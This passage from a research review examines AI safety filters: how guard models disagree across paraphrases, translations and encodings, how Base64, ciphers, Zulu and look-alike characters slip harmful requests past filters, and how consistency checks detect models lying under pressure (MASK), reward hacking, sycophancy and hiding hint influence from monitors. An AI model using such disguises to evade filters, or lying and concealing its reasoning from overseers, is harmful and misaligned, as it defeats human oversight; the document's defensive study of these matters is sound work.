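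This bias makes the comparison nearly useless as an alarm. If a system raised an alarm whenever a guard flagged the bare query but passed it with the documents, multiplying the average rates suggests that it would go off on about 8% of the harmful queries and 9% of the harmless ones. Ordinary queries would cause fewer false alarms, because She and colleagues chose harmless queries that sound dangerous.

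### High agreement that means little

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as safety judges. They collected 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as hiring. They then had a model reword each response in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first.

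Command-A gave two versions of the same response the same safety verdict 98.37% of the time. But its *Krippendorff's alpha*, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.08, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across translations of the responses, agreement was 98.67% and alpha was 0.09.

The measure compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that would occur if the judge handed out the same verdicts at random:

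$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For the reworded responses, $D_o$ is 1.63%, so an alpha of 0.08 implies that $D_e$ is about 1.77%. Random verdicts would therefore have agreed about 98.23% of the time. Chance agreement is this high only if nearly all the verdicts are the same, and these figures imply that Command-A called about 99.1% of the versions safe.

In 10,000 pairs of versions, this works out to roughly:

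| Verdicts on the two versions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 9,829 |
| One safe, one unsafe | 163 |
| Both unsafe | 8 |

When Command-A labeled one version of a response unsafe, it labeled another version unsafe only about 9% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had lower raw agreement than Command-A (84.84%) but a much higher alpha (0.65). It labeled most responses unsafe and usually repeated that verdict on other versions.

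If disagreement between versions of an input triggers an alarm, the raw disagreement rate shows how often the alarm will go off, and alpha shows whether the verdicts depend on the content. An alarm built on Command-A would rarely go off, but a split verdict would be weak evidence about the response, because the judge's "unsafe" verdicts hardly ever recur when the wording changes.

Some of these disagreements may be reasonable, because the rewordings included stronger and weaker endorsements of the same advice, and cautious advice can be safer. Others may be random, because the judges ran at their default settings, which allow some variation between runs.

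### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and a check catches 80% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The check raises 800 true alarms and, from the other 999,000 prompts, 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are real.

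In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, the detection rate is $r$ and the false positive rate is $q$, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)q}.$$

The next table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the false positive rate. The values 0.54% and 4.28% are the lowest and highest rates at which paraphrases changed a "safe" verdict in Pinneri and Louizos's tests.

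| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 799 | 50% |
| 0.54% | 5,395 | 13% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7% |
| 4.28% | 42,757 | 2% |

Half of the alarms will be real only if fewer than one in a thousand harmless prompts triggers an alarm. JailGuard's rate of 13.8% is far higher. Classifiers may change their verdicts less often on ordinary traffic than on responses to ToxiGen prompts, but an operator would need to measure that on the service's own prompts.

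An alarm that is wrong 93% of the time can be used to choose which prompts get a slower check, though it can't justify blocking users. In the first example, the alarm flags 10,790 prompts, about 1% of the traffic, and attacks are 74 times as common among them as in the full set. Suppose a slower model then checks these prompts, catching 90% of the attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 720 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, so 88% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

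This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes tend to overlap, so that the second check wrongly flags 20% of the harmless prompts that the first wrongly flagged, only 26% of the final alarms are real. Together, the checks also miss 280 of the 1,000 attacks, and the first check still has to transform and re-judge every prompt. Weng and colleagues mention a related framework, Trust-or-Escalate, in which a judge model gives no verdict when its confidence is too low.

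Developers can also use disagreement before deployment to compare the stability of several guards. As She and colleagues point out, measuring a flip rate requires no correct labels, so the text can be unlabeled. The comparison doesn't show which guard is most accurate.

### Training guard models to be consistent

A developer can try to remove the disagreement instead of using it as a signal. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score of each group of paraphrases as the target reduced flips by pushing scores upward, but the guards then called too much text safe and accuracy fell.

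Their alternative takes account of the shape of the scores. It converts each score $p$ into log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and finds the quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, which divide the sorted values into four equal groups. It then computes the skewness

$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

If some paraphrases score much higher than the rest, $B$ is positive and the target is a low percentile, such as the 25th. If some score much lower, $B$ is negative and the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile. Training then reduces the average absolute difference between each score and the target.

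In an invented example, five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Their average is 0.50, which is on the boundary, and their skewness is about 0.8. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.25, and the guard learns to classify all five versions as unsafe.

Training also raises the low scores when most versions look safe and a few look unsafe. This prevents a false alarm if the low scores are mistakes, but it hides a real warning if those few versions made the harm easier to see.

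After training, the average flip rate across the three confidence bands fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, which Pinneri and Louizos describe as a reduction in variability of about 58%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate human-labeled benchmark, rose for five of the six guards, including Llama Guard 3 8B, which went from 72.5% to 74.5%.

However, the average across bands can fall without any verdict becoming more stable. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant to make a model more or less confident. This can't move a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts, but the average still fell from 36.1% to 21.1% because responses moved between bands.

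Flip rates on either side of 0.5 avoid this problem.

| Guard model | Rated unsafe, before → after training | Rated safe, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
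| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

Training made "unsafe" verdicts more stable for all six guards but "safe" verdicts less stable for five of them. The average flip rate for responses rated safe rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. In the example with a million prompts, that increase would add about 10,000 false alarms. Perhaps the cautious targets lowered many scores and left more safe responses close to the boundary. An operator who trains a guard this way should measure the alarm's false positive rate again.

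### Training chat models to be consistent

Irpan and colleagues trained chat models to treat a jailbreak like the plain request inside it. They used only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. They warn that training without this filter could make a model consistently unsafe.

Training on the responses reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. It also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that look dangerous. The model answered 75.5% of these on average, compared with 88.3% after training that matched its internal activations. But the average attack success rate across two benchmarks was 38.1% after activation matching and 5.7% after response matching. The two methods reduced *sycophancy*, the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken opinion, about equally.

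*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) similarly pairs 100 harmful requests with their jailbreak versions. Other follow-up work has examined what consistency training teaches a model, which is relevant to whether the disagreement that remains after training is more informative.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models, which answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Correct and wrong hints lost about the same amount of influence, whereas a trained model would ideally resist wrong hints and still benefit from correct ones.

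A check that compares answers with and without the hint would therefore flag both misleading and helpful hints less often after training, without getting much better at telling them apart. None of these papers tests such a check before and after training, so this evidence is only indirect.

The training also didn't remove the underlying weakness. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put a hint at the end of the prompt, activation matching and a similar method that matches attention patterns removed less than a tenth of the errors caused by wrong hints. Resetting a small group of the models' attention heads to their values without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, about as many as before training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Comparing answers with and without the hint could still reveal these errors,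 since removing the hint changes the answer.

Training can hide a hint's influence from a person or program reading the model's reasoning, even when comparing the model's answers with and without the hint could still detect it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, looked at cases in which a hint still changed the answer after training. Models trained to reproduce their responses to prompts without the hint mentioned it less often in these cases, because those responses had no hint to mention.

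Their alternative, rate matching, trains only how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let $p$ be that rate with the hint and $p_0$ the rate without it, and let $t$ be 1 if a particular response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$-(p - p_0)(t - p).$$

If a hint raises the rate from 5% to 40%, a response that follows it gets a reward of −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the hint. On five kinds of hint not used in training, rate matching reduced hint-following at least as well as response matching and did not significantly reduce mentions of the hint. On the kind used in training, however, one of the two models mentioned the hint less often.

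Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave models various faults and then trained them to be consistent. Activation matching reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, by an average of 55 percentage points, but increased sycophancy by 19 points. The reward hacking took many forms, whereas the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement that the training could reinforce.

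The two results don't contradict each other, because Africa and Mani started from models that were already sycophantic, while Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary ones. In one test question, a user gives a wrong greatest common divisor and asks whether it is right. A paraphrase keeps the mistake, so a reliably sycophantic model would confirm it in both versions, and the disagreement score would stay near zero.

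## Translated, encoded and visually altered text

Developers train many safety filters mostly on English, but the chat models behind them can often interpret dozens of languages and decode simple ciphers. If someone sends a harmful request in a form that only the chat model can interpret, the filter passes the raw version but would flag a plain English one. The two results disagree because the filter can't interpret the raw text.

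Disagreement between the raw and transformed versions of an input isn't good evidence of an attack, even when its cause is known. Most people who write in Urdu do so because they speak it, and programmers send encoded text every day. A useful check has to separate these users from people who choose a form of text to get past the filter.

### Safety gaps between languages

The safety gap between languages used to be very large. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data raised their success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. Some newer guard models reportedly cover 17 or even 119 languages, but older ones still miss many harmful prompts. In *SingGuard* (2026), about 95% of the prompts that Llama Guard 3 flagged in two multilingual collections were harmful,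 but it found only 58% of the harmful prompts in one collection and 29% in the other.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the possible reasons for such gaps in chat models. They used 315 prompts from MultiJail, a collection of mostly harmful requests, in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families in 61 configurations, each a model with particular randomness settings. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 judged whether the responses were safe, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with two human reviewers at least 93% of the time.

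The analysis uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. The chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, and $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to all prompts. The factor $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The remaining term, $\tau_{iL}$, is the gap for one prompt in one language, after accounting for everything else. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

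In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 2$ and $\beta = \delta = 0$, the model responds safely 88% of the time in English. In a language with $\gamma = 0.2$, the rate falls to 86% for a typical prompt and to 45% for a prompt with $\tau = 2$.

Poor translation explains only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Four automatic measures of translation quality had an average correlation of about −0.10 with $\tau$. Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with $\tau$. Translation errors do explain some of the most extreme cases. For example, a question about hot-wiring a car was translated into Bengali as a question about warming one up.

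Native speakers then reviewed 30 prompts that had a perfect translation rating and one of the largest gaps. In 12 of them, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the faithful translation also changed how the request came across, for instance by making it seem less threatening, less specific or more formal. One prompt was a request for the home address of a named partner at an American firm, and the reviewer thought Thai readers wouldn't easily see it as dangerous. The review covered only prompts with extreme gaps, so it can't show whether such shifts are less common among other prompts.

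English had the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 for Grok and all four for DeepSeek. The Grok models responded unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali prompts doesn't explain the difference, because correcting for it changed the rates by less than a percentage point. The GPT models more often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

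### Translation as the second view

These results weaken the case for translating a prompt into English and treating a changed response as a warning. Even a perfect translation can make a request sound more or less threatening, so the responses may differ even if nobody has tampered with the prompt. With a model like Grok, the English version may also get the harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that responses in languages with little training data varied more between attempts, so a single comparison will sometimes detect only random variation.

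*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) measured how often translation changes a moderation verdict. Five models labeled about 4,500 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in Urdu and then in each model's own English translation. Some posts used Latin letters or mixed Urdu with English.

| Model | Label changed | Harmful in English, normal in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
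| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The posts came from ordinary social media datasets and were not designed to exploit the language gap, yet an alarm for any changed label would flag between a sixth and a third of them. The last column covers the cases that matter most to a moderator, in which the translation may reveal harm that the model missed in Urdu. The rates compare only the model's two verdicts, so they don't show how often the English verdict was right.

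The choice of translator also affects the result. In a second test with 125 posts and three of the models, translating the Urdu posts into English changed the labels for 12.0% to 15.2% of posts with Google Translate and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB-200, an open translation model. Labels differed between the two English versions for 13.6% to 23.2% of posts, about as often as between the Urdu posts and their translations. An alarm based on changed labels could therefore reflect either a language gap or the translator's choice of words.

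The filter can also wrongly flag harmless text in its raw form. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual guard model that was first trained on data in which only the harmful half had been translated. The model learned to associate any non-Latin script with harm, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Comparing this verdict with the one on an English translation would reveal the mistake, but an alarm triggered by every disagreement would flag the harmless sentence as an attack.

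Translation seems to work better as a second view when the harm is obvious. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judge models assess the same responses in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The table shows how often each judge gave the same safety verdict across languages, with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, in parentheses. The first column covers advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, and the second covers requests involving violence, self-harm, crime or political misuse.

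| Judge | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% (0.46) | 94.7% (0.80) |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% (undefined) | 84.6% (0.50) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% (0.58) | 93.8% (0.76) |
| Command-A | 98.7% (0.09) | 94.6% (0.37) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% (0.51) | 97.4% (0.79) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% (0.29) | 95.5% (0.75) |

For overt harms, four of the six judges have an alpha of at least 0.75, so their verdicts mostly depended on the content rather than the language. For advice and decisions, no alpha exceeds 0.58. GPT-4o mini gave every version the same verdict there, so its alpha is undefined and comparing versions would never have flagged a response. It had also written all the responses it was judging. The figures for overt harms come from only 56 responses, each in six languages.

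### Decoding a prompt before judging it

With encoded text, a defender can often recover the original exactly, which no translator can guarantee. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, added a decoding step to the guard model Llama Guard 3. It handles three disguises: Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits; the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet; and translation into Zulu. The system works as follows:

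1. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, it identifies the language and translates Zulu into English.
3. If the text isn't Zulu, it tries every possible Caesar shift and stops at the first result that a language detector recognizes as English.
4. A version of Llama Guard with extra training judges the resulting text.

The extra training used 940 jailbreak prompts and covered the same ten kinds of attack as the test. The next table shows how many attacks Llama Guard and the full system caught.

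| Disguise | Llama Guard | DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Translation into Zulu | 32.7% | 76.3% |

Yang and colleagues also tested decoding and the extra training separately. They don't report false positive rates, but readers can calculate them from the summary score, $\sqrt{r(1-q)}$, where $r$ is the detection rate and $q$ is the false positive rate.

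| Version | Attacks caught, all ten kinds | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With extra training | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

With decoding alone, the guard caught many more attacks without raising more false alarms, but decoding added less than two points once the guard had the extra training. If decoding affects only the three disguised kinds of attack, these numbers imply that the trained guard caught about 81% of them without decoding. The guard may have learned to treat the disguise itself as unsafe, since every prompt in its extra training was labeled "unsafe". The false positive rates can't rule this out because the 2,000 safe prompts were ordinary instructions from a standard training set. The test included no harmless text in Base64 or a cipher and no set of harmless Zulu prompts.

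DecipherGuard never compares verdicts on the raw and decoded text, and a comparison would add little. Llama Guard passes 97% of harmful prompts in Base64, so its verdict on the raw version is almost always "safe". The two verdicts therefore differ in almost exactly the cases where the guard flags the decoded text, so a system can act on that verdict alone. Two other detectors also classify decoded text without comparing verdicts. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a detector that first replaces text resembling Base64 with its decoded form. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) marks the decoded passage and then classifies the prompt, because encoded prompts look harmless to its classifier.

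A guard can also miss an encoded attack even when it can read it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for signs of harmful content in the internal activations of two guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. For one light alteration of the text, they could detect the harmful content inside the guard for 7 or 8 of every 100 harmful prompts that the guard nevertheless passed. Decoding those prompts would give the guard little new information. For true ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the method couldn't establish whether the guards had read any of the content. These guards, which had no extra training like DecipherGuard's, also showed little sign of reacting to the encoding itself.

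### Spotting encoded text without decoding it

A defender may not need a second view to detect encoded text. Before a language model reads a prompt, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and common words usually get a single token each. A cipher turns common words into unfamiliar strings, which the tokenizer splits into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) use this in *Broken-Token* to detect encoded text by measuring the average number of characters per token.

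In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer divides a 613-character passage of a speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter's threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, and it flags text that falls below it, so it flags only the encoded version. The calculation adds almost no computation, since the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

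Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and encoded versions of them, using five encodings and four tokenizers. Accuracy ranged from 99.1% to 99.9%, although they seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which suggests that nearly all the errors on those four were plain prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. If so, the false positive rate was about 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the tokenizer.

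The simple version of the filter confuses ordinary Chinese and Arabic with encoded English because they also have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan solve this with GPT-2's older tokenizer, which splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, showing that the script isn't Latin. They don't test encoded Chinese or Arabic. If only part of a prompt is encoded, the average number of characters per token may look normal for the whole prompt, so the filter has to check short stretches of about five tokens. Checking more stretches makes it more likely to flag something harmless, such as a tracking number. The filter also can't detect attacks written in ordinary language, such as fluent jailbreaks.

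Decoding improves on this simpler test when people often send encoded text for harmless reasons. If almost nobody does, an operator can flag everything that looks encoded, which also covers ciphers that the system can't decode. On a service for programmers, that rule would block ordinary work. One pair of training examples in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, contains a harmless request to decode "Hello World" from Base64 and a harmful request to carry out a hidden instruction. A test for encoding flags both, but a guard that reads the decoded text can separate them.

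Suppose 50 of 1,000 encoded prompts hide a harmful request. The characters-per-token filter would flag nearly all 1,000, so only 5% of its alarms would be real. If DecipherGuard's 98.7% detection rate for Base64 and 1.1% false positive rate applied to these prompts, it would catch 49 attacks and flag about 10 harmless prompts, so about 83% of its alarms would be real. Nobody has measured DecipherGuard's false positive rate on harmless encoded text, so its actual advantage could be smaller.

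### Chinese text with altered characters

Some alterations change how text looks but leave it readable to people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested whether models can still moderate Chinese posts after such changes. They made matched versions of 980 posts from three existing datasets, either splitting characters into their visible parts or replacing them with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two people shown the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time.

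Twelve models labeled each version as hostile, abusive, harmless or too dependent on context to decide. In 176,916 comparisons, the alterations lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points. When models labeled the original correctly, they mislabeled the altered version 24.3% of the time. The share of harmful posts that models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other posts that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points. Disagreement between the two versions therefore occurs on harmless posts as well as harmful ones.

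Altering only the words that determined the label, such as an insult, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, altering only the surrounding words lowered it by 2.1, and altering both lowered it by 8.5.

Wang and colleagues also tried warning the models that the text might be deliberately disguised. The next table gives average accuracy on a balanced subset of 157 posts, which the models received either as text or as an image of the text.

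| Input | Original | Split characters | Look-alike symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no warning | 65.1% | 60.0% | 54.6% |
| Text, with warning | 64.4% | 60.3% | 56.0% |
| Image, no warning | 64.3% | 56.0% | 57.6% |
| Image, with warning | 64.8% | 57.0% | 58.6% |

The warning raised accuracy on altered posts by 0.3 to 1.4 points, recovering only a small part of the loss. Even on the original posts, the models agreed with the reference labels only about 65% of the time. The labels were hard to settle, with two independent annotators reaching a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.33 before they reconciled their differences.

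The models had to write out the text they saw and the message they thought it contained before giving a label. Between 26.5% and 38.9% of responses recovered the message well enough but still got the label wrong, depending on how strictly the researchers compared these transcriptions with the originals. A filter that restored the original characters would therefore fix only some of the errors. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating unusual writing as harmful in itself, since people use mixed scripts, dialect spellings and creative typography for ordinary reasons.

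### Normalization in deployed filters

OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to AI models, offers a filter that compares raw and normalized text. The filter searches each message for phrases typical of prompt injections. It also searches a normalized copy, with invisible characters removed and look-alike letters replaced by ordinary ones. If a phrase turns up only in the normalized copy, the filter reports it under a separate label for disguised injections. It also decodes Base64 and searches the result. The customer decides whether the filter logs a match, deletes it or blocks the request. The AI model never receives the normalized copy.

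This alarm requires more than a difference between the two texts, because normalization changes many everyday characters. It turns a circled one (①) into an ordinary 1, and the single character ㎏, common in East Asian text, into the two letters "kg". A shopping list that reads "① rice, 2 ㎏" therefore differs from its normalized version, although its writer has hidden nothing. PromptShield's *Unicode Normalization Detector* reports any such change, but rates these two as low severity and describes them as typically benign. It gives a medium rating to the Roman numeral Ⅸ, which becomes "IX", and to ㍿, a Japanese abbreviation for "stock company", which expands from one character to four.

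If 2% of a million harmless messages contained characters like these, an alarm for any change in the text would flag 20,000 messages. If one in a thousand of those 20,000 matched an injection phrase only after normalization, an alarm that requires a new match would flag 20.

Requiring a match doesn't prevent every false alarm. OpenRouter's filter flags lines beginning with "System:" as attempts to imitate the developer's instructions, and because it ignores accents, it also flags lines beginning with "Systém:". "Systém" is Czech for "system", and a Czech user describing a computer problem might well start a line that way. OpenRouter says ordinary Russian, Greek, Japanese and accented Latin text doesn't set off these detectors by itself, but its documentation gives no false positive rate. OpenRouter advises customers to log matches on their own traffic before blocking requests.

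## Consistency checks for dishonest answers

The checks described so far are meant to detect outsiders trying to fool a model. Researchers have also compared a model's answers to detect dishonesty by the model itself. Suppose a chatbot tells a shopper that a phone's battery lasts two days, but says eight hours when asked the same question outside the sales setting. The contradiction suggests that the chatbot lied to the shopper.

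A contradiction can have other causes, however, and a fair test has to rule them out.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Random variation | The answers also differ when the model gets the same question twice |
| Ignorance | The answers vary even when nothing favors a particular answer |
| Sensitivity to wording | Harmless rewording changes the answer, in no particular direction |
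| Role-play | The false answer belongs to a part the model is playing, and nobody was meant to believe it |
| Dishonesty | The model answers neutral questions consistently, but gives a different answer when a falsehood would serve some goal |

The check also fails when a model gives the same false answer in both settings, because there is no disagreement to detect. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked it follow-up questions. The model reaffirmed its lies more than 80% of the time without being told to.

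### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Some contradictions prove that a model has made a mistake even when nobody knows the correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for these in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. Each check starts from a rule that the true answers must obey. If the inputs are related in a way $P$, then the true answers must be related in a way $Q$, so a consistent model satisfies

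$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)).$$

For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. A model that gives the team a 50% chance of winning must therefore give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives it only a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

The chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues compared its ratings of positions that should be equally good. For instance, rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, and neither does making the only legal move. The table shows how often two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

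| Check | Positions | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

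Fluri and colleagues ran four consistency checks on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and a paraphrased question should get the same forecast. Some quantities can move in only one direction, so forecasts of the men's 100-meter world record shouldn't get slower in later years. The forecasts should also satisfy Bayes' rule, $P(B)\,P(A \mid B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$, because both sides equal the probability that events $A$ and $B$ both happen. Each violation gets a score from 0 to 1, and the table shows the share of questions that scored above 0.2.

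| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change in one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just 0.04 reaches the threshold. If a model gives $P(A) = 0.5$, $P(B) = 0.4$, $P(A \mid B) = 0.6$ and $P(B \mid A) = 0.3$, the two sides are 0.24 and 0.15, which differ by 0.09, so the score is 0.3.

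Fluri and colleagues also asked the same question four times to measure random variation, which accounted for less than 20% of the large violations they found with paraphrases. They then tried to make the models more consistent by telling them to work out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposites but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases. A model can therefore do better on one consistency check without becoming more consistent in general.

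The bail test used the records of 1,560 criminal suspects. For each suspect, the researchers made ten altered records that were clearly better or worse, for example by changing the number of earlier crimes. For 78 suspects (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The check assumes that a longer criminal record should never help a suspect, a value judgment few people would dispute.

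These contradictions don't show what caused them or which answer is wrong, and both may be. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could one day help detect lies, on the assumption that it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. Their results show that such a detector might also flag many answers that aren't lies. GPT-4 had no apparent reason to deceive anyone about the future, yet a detector with a threshold of 0.2 would have flagged one in eight of the paraphrased questions.

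### Comparing an answer with a belief

To identify a lie, a test also needs evidence of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They treat a model's answer to neutral questions as its belief if the answer is stable, then pressure the model to say something else.

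MASK has 1,500 items. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard page gives a sample question, which asks whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test might go as follows, with an invented pressure prompt and invented related questions:

1. The tester asks the question three times in a neutral setting, and the model says no each time.
2. The tester asks two related questions. The model says that woolly mammoths are extinct and that no zoo keeps one, which fits its first answer.
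3. In a new conversation, the prompt makes the model the zoo's publicity assistant and tells it to sell more tickets. A parent asks whether the children will see living mammoths.
4. A judge model reduces each response to "yes", "no" or no clear answer, and a program compares the results.

MASK classifies the model's answer to the parent as a lie if it says yes, as honest if it says no, and as an evasion if it only praises the exhibition.

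The first two steps separate lying from not knowing. If the neutral answers contradict one another, MASK records that the model has no belief, and nothing it tells the parent counts as a lie. If the model gives the same false answer to the neutral questions and under pressure, it is inaccurate but honest. About a quarter of the leaderboard items don't need the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the relevant fact.

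The stability requirement filters out most guesses but not every weak belief. A model that picked yes or no at random would give three matching answers a quarter of the time, and the related questions would expose many of these cases. A model that says no 90% of the time would give three matching answers about 73% of the time. It would also contradict its usual answer one time in ten even without pressure, and MASK could record that as a lie.

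### Lying rates

The next table shows results for seven of the models Ren and colleagues tested. The last column gives the share of items on which a model lied at least once when given the same pressure prompt ten times.

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Lied at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 67.4% |
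| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 20.7% | 30.9% | 64.0% |
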